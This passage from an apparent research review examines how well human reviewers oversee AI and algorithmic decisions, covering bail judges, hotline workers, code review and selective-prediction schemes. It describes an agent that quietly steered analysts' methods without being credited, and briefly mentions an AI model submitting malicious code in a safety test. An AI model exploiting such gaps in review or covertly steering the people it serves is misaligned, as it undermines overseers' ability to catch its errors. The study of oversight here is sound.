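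The agent's influence on the final recommendation was much weaker, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. But the earlier choices changed the estimate that the recommendation was based on, and with a threshold of 3% to 4%, a different method could turn a pass into a fail. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would have checked the step that the agent directly influenced least.

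Having a view beforehand gave analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards they could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more their work than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An organisation therefore can't find out how much an agent shaped a report by asking the person who signed it.

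Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, and it can't measure how often they catch an agent's errors. Someone with no strong preference between two sound methods loses little by taking the one an assistant suggests. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But all 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so the comparison between working with and without AI was not randomized.

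The study has several limitations. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary assistant might present both. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect but more for the weaker findings.

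In this experiment, coin flips made the analysts' assistants lean different ways. The influence is harder to dismiss in ordinary use, where thousands of analysts may work with the same model and receive the same suggestion. Their reports could then agree because of the model's tendencies, and a second analyst brought in to check the first would probably have had the same advice.

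## Records of reviewers at work

Outside experiments, an employer usually knows how often its reviewers override the model but not which outputs were wrong, and the override rate reveals little by itself. With p for the model's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate, as before,

override rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Very different values of p, c and f can give the same result. Each team in the table reviews 10,000 outputs and overrides 200 of them, or 2%.

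| Team | Model's error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, good model | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 200 | 160 |
| Inattentive reviewers, poor model | 20% | 6% | 1% | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Reviewers who object at random, good model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 200 | 392 |

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way. An override rate limits the share of errors reviewers can have caught, but a manager can calculate that limit only after an audit of how many outputs are wrong. If the audit finds that 20% are wrong and reviewers override 2%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. In a few workplaces, researchers have been able to determine afterwards which outputs, or which overrides, were wrong.

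### Hotline workers and a faulty risk score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016, the county gave its workers a tool that uses public records to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest of these risks for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

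For some time the tool displayed some wrong scores because its database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained a different value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which workers were free to decide. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to study how workers responded to the errors.

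Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label, even though rejecting the label meant asking a supervisor.

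The social workers' visits provide a check that doesn't depend on the recalculated score. Among the screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had therefore picked out families whom the visiting social workers judged to need help.

The call workers had good information besides the score. They had heard the caller describe the allegation, and they could open the county's records on the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. These records were correct even when the tool had misread them. Many of the workers had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a report from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not vary any of it to test this.

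The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. Someone who decides mainly on the call and the file, and gives the score a little weight, will depart from it most often when it is wrong. This protects families as well as noticing the error would, but it doesn't get the fault repaired. The tool displayed only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped workers detect the fault, or might have led them to trust that summary and stop opening the files.

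Workers often investigated when the score was too low, but when it was too high, they were clearly more sceptical only in the top range. Even in that range, they investigated 57% of the wrongly scored reports, compared with about 45% of all reports. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, so the 43% they didn't investigate is only a rough estimate of how often they caught the error.

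Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share that workers screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. But in the later period, the share hardly varied with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score didn't affect decisions about these families, it can't easily explain the rise. Perhaps the fault distorted scores most for families with long records, since it replaced counts with zeros, and a long record is hard to miss once a worker opens the file.

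### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The hotline study mostly compared decisions with the score that a working tool would have displayed, so it can't show whether people improve on such a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

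A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored both risks from 1 to 6 and recommended detention in about 16% of cases, those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

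Some of those overrides reflect only a difference in strictness, since a lenient judge will release people whom the algorithm would detain even if both rank defendants identically. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 16 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choice of whom to release led to four additional cases.

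The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Defendants below a given risk score were therefore alike, on average, from one judge to the next. If a judge released nearly all of them, their rate of misconduct approximated the whole group's. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at many risk scores so that they could match every judge's release rate.

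By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify with confidence which ones did better, but Angelova and colleagues corrected the overall shares for that imprecision.

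The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, the researchers would have had to guess how detained defendants would have behaved, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Several methods of extrapolation gave similar answers, as did counting only missed court dates or only new arrests. The comparison also assumes that judges share the law's aim. A judge who released a parent to keep a family together would count as less skilled if the parent then missed a hearing.

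Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the stronger judges by their override rates. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

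The hotline workers probably did better partly because they knew more. They had spoken to the caller and could search the family's file. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that consisted largely of the algorithm's inputs, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The hotline's tool was also broken some of the time, which gave its users more errors to correct. By the break-even rule for review, a person who improves the results of a faulty tool can worsen those of a sound one.

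### What moves agreement besides accuracy

Reviewers also change how often they agree with a model for reasons unrelated to it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, bail judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

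A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. Releasing someone who then commits a crime may be less damaging to a judge who can point to official advice.

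The same incentive affects officials with much less power than a judge. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system turns out to have been right.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, they did so in just under one case in 100. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a German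 internet research institute.

In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so satisfaction among clerks is unlikely to explain the low override rate. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, for which job centres offered little. Even if every override had moved someone out of that profile, clerks would have moved only about 3% of the people in it. The state audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there, a pattern that so few overrides could not have corrected.

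The count may still miss some of the clerks' influence. They recorded a person's main obstacle to finding work by choosing from 22 set answers. A clerk who expected a result they disagreed with could choose a different answer, and the system would register no override. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while clerks in others treated it as one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as well as to the clerks' own thinking. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified the data it used.

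Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending, and the estimate informs decisions about leave and parole. The tool uses a fixed statistical formula, not machine learning. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with it are "validators", who confirm or change the risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an official who said that validators agree with the tool in at least 95% of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, concludes that people seem to accept the result by default in most cases.

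That may be true, but the 95% figure isn't enough to establish it. In an official study from 2014, over four in five inmates whom the tool rated as medium or high risk did not reoffend. The validators didn't necessarily miss an error in each of those cases, because if every inmate in a group has a 20% chance of reoffending, about four in five won't reoffend even though the estimate is right. To judge the validators' work, the prison service would have to compare the outcomes of inmates whose ratings the validators changed with those of similar inmates whose ratings they left alone.

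### Drug alerts that doctors usually dismiss

Doctors, by contrast, dismiss a large share of the warnings from hospital prescribing software, which mostly applies fixed rules to flag allergies, clashing drugs and unsuitable doses. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts over three years at a large American academic health centre. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers also checked patients' records for a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% of that sample appropriate.

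| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were justified and almost none of the kidney overrides were. Many recorded allergies are old or mild, and the patient may have taken the drug since without trouble. Kidney function is harder to judge without looking at a blood test. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would therefore make prescribers spend time on useless allergy warnings, when it needed them to read the kidney warnings.

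The researchers judged the overrides from records and did not measure how many patients came to harm. The figures are also more than a decade old, and software has changed since. But most organisations could use the method, because it needs only a sample of overrides and an expert to re-read them. The expert would also have to re-read a sample of approvals to find the errors that reviewers accepted.

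### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers normally review each other's changes before adding them to a product, and the software they use for this records every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. The company provided AI tools without spending limits. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of changes were labelled as written by AI.

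The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. Human reviewers reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes.

| Kind of review | Before the target | April 2026 |
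|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but most of the increase was silent approvals. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of this, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

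After the target, a change written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than another change of similar size by the same developer in the same month. It drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues doubt that rework caused the delay. The delay looks more like the approval bottleneck expected from queue arithmetic. The queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes with automated approval alone.

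None of this produced a visible rise in later reversals. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The records can't separate these explanations, because automated review expanded for everybody at the same time.

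Reversals are also a weak measure of quality, since a change is reversed only after somebody notices a fault. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss customer incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers also learn the code by reading it. If they review less, the company may notice the loss only when something breaks and few people understand the part that failed. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its doubling of output may be near the top of what others could expect. A smaller increase would create less of a bottleneck.

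Public software projects show a similar shift, with more exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

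*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little stake in a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A cautious project would want the opposite, since newcomers are less likely to know what their change might break. Human reviewers can still stop harmful changes. In July 2026, the maintainer of a real software project refused malicious code that an AI model had submitted during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

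Reviewers may turn to AI because they can't keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI to help them review. Its interviews suggest that a growing volume of changes pushed people towards AI review, though the survey's correlations don't establish the cause. Most (67%) edited, checked or discussed the AI's comments, and between 13% and 23% let AI produce comments on its own.

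### 1.2 seconds per medical claim

Reviewers at the software company had each change in front of them, but doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, seem to have denied claims without examining the patients' records. In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on company documents, that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

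Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the code for a procedure with the codes for the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match. Cigna said this is simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, and involves no algorithms or AI. It also said the process resembles one used by Medicare, the US government's health programme for older people. According to Cigna, Medicare staff reject such claims without offering the physician a discussion with another doctor, whereas Cigna's medical directors review them and are available to talk.

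Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, a doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds adds almost nothing to the rule that selected the claim, so the result is only as good as the rule. The rule may be quite good. If nearly all the mismatched claims fell outside the patients' cover, careful reading would have changed few decisions. The time per case doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and appeals would reveal only some of them, because many patients pay or give up. The Hospitalist reported that members who sued Cigna in California allege that it denied necessary care without a thorough and fair review.

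Other Cigna reviews were slower but also timed. PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, republished a later ProPublica article about dashboards that tracked how quickly Cigna's doctors worked in early 2022. The dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled messages from colleagues who thought four minutes was too short for careful work. By setting such targets, an employer in effect decides what share of errors its reviewers will catch, usually without measuring that share.

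### Doctors after months of AI assistance

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned their job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start afterwards would resist its errors equally well. Experienced workers may also lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge argued in 1983 about plant operators.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors in Poland became less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Four centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations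 done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

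After they had started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 when working without it than they had before (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive when they search alone.

The comparison has no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. Examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table gives some support to these objections, since doctors found adenomas less often even with AI than before they had it. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so if AI helped these doctors too,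 something besides loss of skill must have lowered the results.

The gap between the two later groups is 2.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, and it would measure the help AI gave during the examination rather than any loss of skill. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to forget how to find an adenoma. A change in attention is more plausible, and it might reverse quickly if the software were permanently removed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and test doctors at all centres without it at intervals.

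The possibility matters most to a hospital that plans for its doctors to take over if the software fails. Its plan would probably rely on the detection rate from before the software arrived. If the Polish result is due to a loss of skill, the plan would overestimate the doctors' detection rate by about 27% (28.4% instead of 22.4%).

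## Tests of ways to improve human review

If its reviewers miss errors, an organisation can try changing how they work before hiring more reviewers. It can warn them about the model, show them the model's reasons, have them judge each case before seeing the model's output, insert known errors into their work, or send them only the doubtful cases. A method is useful only if it helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, rather than just making them more suspicious.

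### Warnings about AI errors

A warning is easy to add because it takes only one screen of text, and it should make people look at the evidence before they accept a suggestion. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants played clinicians who classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples they saw an AI's suggestion, which was wrong on all ten samples with one mixture of cells and right on the other 50. They then classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they kept making its error.

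Among the 175 university students in the first experiment, those told that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading samples. The error rate was 20% for those told that 80% of the suggestions were right, and 29% for those given neither figure. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error, but the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

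The second experiment, with 198 people from an online recruitment site, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated it with 243 people and added a group who never saw the AI's suggestions.

| Experiment and group | Misleading samples misclassified, first phase | Same mixture, second phase (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Second, with warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second, no warning | 30% | 28% |
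| Third, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but had no clear effect in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, errors fell from an average of about 32% to 24%. In the third, people who used the AI with a warning still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute see a lasting benefit because, once the AI was off, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used it. This is weak evidence, since the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

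Participants mostly knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of those who saw no warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the AI on many of the samples it got wrong. None of the messages in the three experiments described where the AI tended to go wrong, and a warning that did so might help more.

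In the first experiment, the messages did not noticeably increase errors on the other samples. But the task was easy enough that people who distrusted the AI could see the right answer for themselves. On harder tasks, more suspicious reviewers would probably also reject more of the AI's right answers.

Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing between job applicants checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could be wrong. Stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists positive or negative information about an AI before they read mammograms, but the information did not significantly change their decisions.

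### Showing the model's reasons

A model's explanation gives the reviewer something to check besides the answer. If a credit model declines an applicant for missed payments and the file shows none, the loan officer has found an error. But a plausible reason makes an answer more convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, and some people take the fact that a reason is given as a sign of competence.

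Suppose explanations make reviewers accept 5 percentage points more of both correct and incorrect outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, reviewers would wrongly reject 490 fewer correct outputs and miss 10 more errors. Total errors would fall, although reviewers had become no better at spotting them. The change would be harmful overall only if a missed error did more than 49 times as much damage as a false alarm. If an experiment reports only accuracy, explanations can therefore appear to improve reviewers' judgment when they only make reviewers agree with the model more often.

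Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan got the best result with practising experts, in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammogram examinations without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's rating. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the rating before making their own decision, they followed 65 of 180 altered ratings (36%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them.

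The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, when they were reading the same examinations for the third time. The rounds were at least a month apart, but familiarity with the images or the AI may still explain part of the drop. Giving half the radiologists the heatmaps first would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of familiarity.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is stronger evidence on the other side because it involved far more clinicians. Showing them which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used hardly helped. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

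Much of this disagreement may be due to differences in how hard the explanations are to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from a credit decision to the relevant line of a bank statement would meet that condition, but a heatmap often wouldn't, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the bright patch is a tumour. The displays of agents' steps that Microsoft tested had a similar weakness, since many participants ended up redoing the task.

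Explanations also take time to read. At 20 seconds each, reading 10,000 of them would take seven reviewers a full working day, so an operator might show them only on request or only for cases that a reviewer is about to reject.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can't adopt the AI's answer without noticing that the two differ. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick, habitual decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

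The best-known positive result is from 2021, when Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 online workers to choose substitute ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these workers followed wrong suggestions less often than workers who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well. Because the comparison pools three procedures, it provides little evidence about the effect of choosing first. Workers found these procedures more demanding and liked them less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

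Later results are mixed at best. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong, which supports judging first. But *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which none of three forcing procedures reduced the influence of biased recommendations. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound trial either. In the Milan study, radiologists who saw the AI's rating only after their own first reading wrongly moved towards it in 34% of altered cases, almost as many as the 36% in which radiologists went wrong when they saw the rating first.

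Judging first exposes a disagreement but does not settle who is right. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI is 96% accurate, as participants in the heart-sound trial had read. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

Given that belief, the doctor should defer to the AI. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% without the doctor knowing, the chance that it is right drops to 20%, and deferring is usually a mistake. The doctor can't choose well without knowing how reliable the AI is now, and making a first judgement doesn't reveal that.

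A doctor's first judgements, made without the AI's help, show how often the doctor normally disagrees with it. If the usual rate is about one sound in five and it climbs to one in two, something has probably changed, and the hospital can investigate or roll the software back. Schlicker and colleagues add that working unaided may help doctors keep their skills.

Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, because they do the whole job unaided. If an unaided judgement takes 5 minutes and comparing it with the AI's answer takes another half minute, 10,000 cases a day require 115 full-time reviewers. If reviewers see the AI's answer from the start and take 3 minutes a case, 63 are enough. Using the slower method on only a random 5% of cases would add about 21 hours of work a day, fewer than three full-time reviewers, and would still yield 500 independent comparisons.

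### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software shows that the weapon was a test; otherwise, it reports the miss. The operator of a model could likewise add outputs known to be wrong to the reviewers' queue. Reviewers would then see errors more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare ones, and they would get prompt feedback.

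Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 outputs are wrong. To raise the share of errors in the queue from 2% to 10%, the operator has to add 889 planted errors. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each takes 44 hours, which requires between five and six reviewers on top of the original 63.

Planted cases would help mostly by making reviewers more willing to object. If they moved the reviewers in the earlier table on rare errors from the strict criterion to the lenient one, those reviewers would catch about 53 more real errors a day but spoil 392 more correct outputs. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm, which might be true of cancer screening but probably not of sorting invoices.

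The calculation fits the finding by Wolfe and colleagues that bursts of frequent targets reduced misses but increased false alarms. Direct evidence from the review of AI outputs is scarce. Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each Claude Code session, so its experiment can't show whether repeated planting would raise the catch rate.

Measurement may be the better reason to plant errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, a single human judgement per output generally can't establish a model's accuracy. Cases with known answers supply the catch rate c and the false alarm rate f. The equation for the override rate can then be rearranged to estimate the model's error rate:

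p = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

If reviewers override 2% of outputs, catch 60% of planted errors and reject 0.8% of outputs known to be right, the model is wrong about 2% of the time. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the model's own. If reviewers catch just 30% of the model's own errors, the true error rate is 4.1%. This is another reason to plant the model's real past mistakes instead of inventing new ones.

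### Sending only doubtful cases to people

In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, at an average of 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

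In selective prediction, the model's own confidence decides which cases a person sees. The operator takes past cases with known answers, records how confident the model was in each, and chooses a threshold. From then on, the system accepts answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c now stands for the share of cases the system accepts, a for the model's accuracy on those cases, and h for the share of the remaining cases that reviewers get right.

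Suppose a model is right on 540 of the 600 cases it is confident about and 260 of the 400 it is doubtful about, or 800 of 1,000 overall. If reviewers decide the 400 doubtful cases and get 90% of them right, the total rises to 540 + 360 = 900. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, it would get only 480 of the 600 accepted cases right, and the total would be 840. Sending only the doubtful cases to reviewers also means that the model is wrong on 35% of the cases they see, instead of 20%, so errors are less rare for them.

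Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much the quality of the confidence score matters. Sixteen AI systems each audited 750 hospital cases and stated their confidence in every answer. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, and the other half to test whether the system and its reviewers would together be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% confidence. No doctors reviewed the doubtful cases, and the researchers assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right.

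| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (50% is guessing) | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems look equal on accuracy alone, but GPT-5.4 would need about a third more human work. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and the ability to rank answers by confidence were almost unrelated, so an operator can't assume that a more accurate model's confidence is a better guide to its errors.

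The estimated accuracies show that the shares of 39.2% and 29.6% are more than the minimum needed to reach 76%. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds aimed at 81% to leave a margin for chance. They could also place a threshold only between confidence levels that a system used. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and passed only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax M3, but it sent 61.9% of cases to reviewers, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. The same problem could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

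The results also depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed 73% of patients correctly without AI. With reviewers at that level of accuracy, Sonnet 5 would pass but GPT-5.4 would not. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the doubtful cases are likely to be hard for people too.

### Confident errors

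Selective prediction does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, because no reviewer sees them. By the figures for Sonnet 5, the arrangement would get about 144 of every 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers would make 30 of these errors, and the other 114 would be wrong answers that the system accepted without review.

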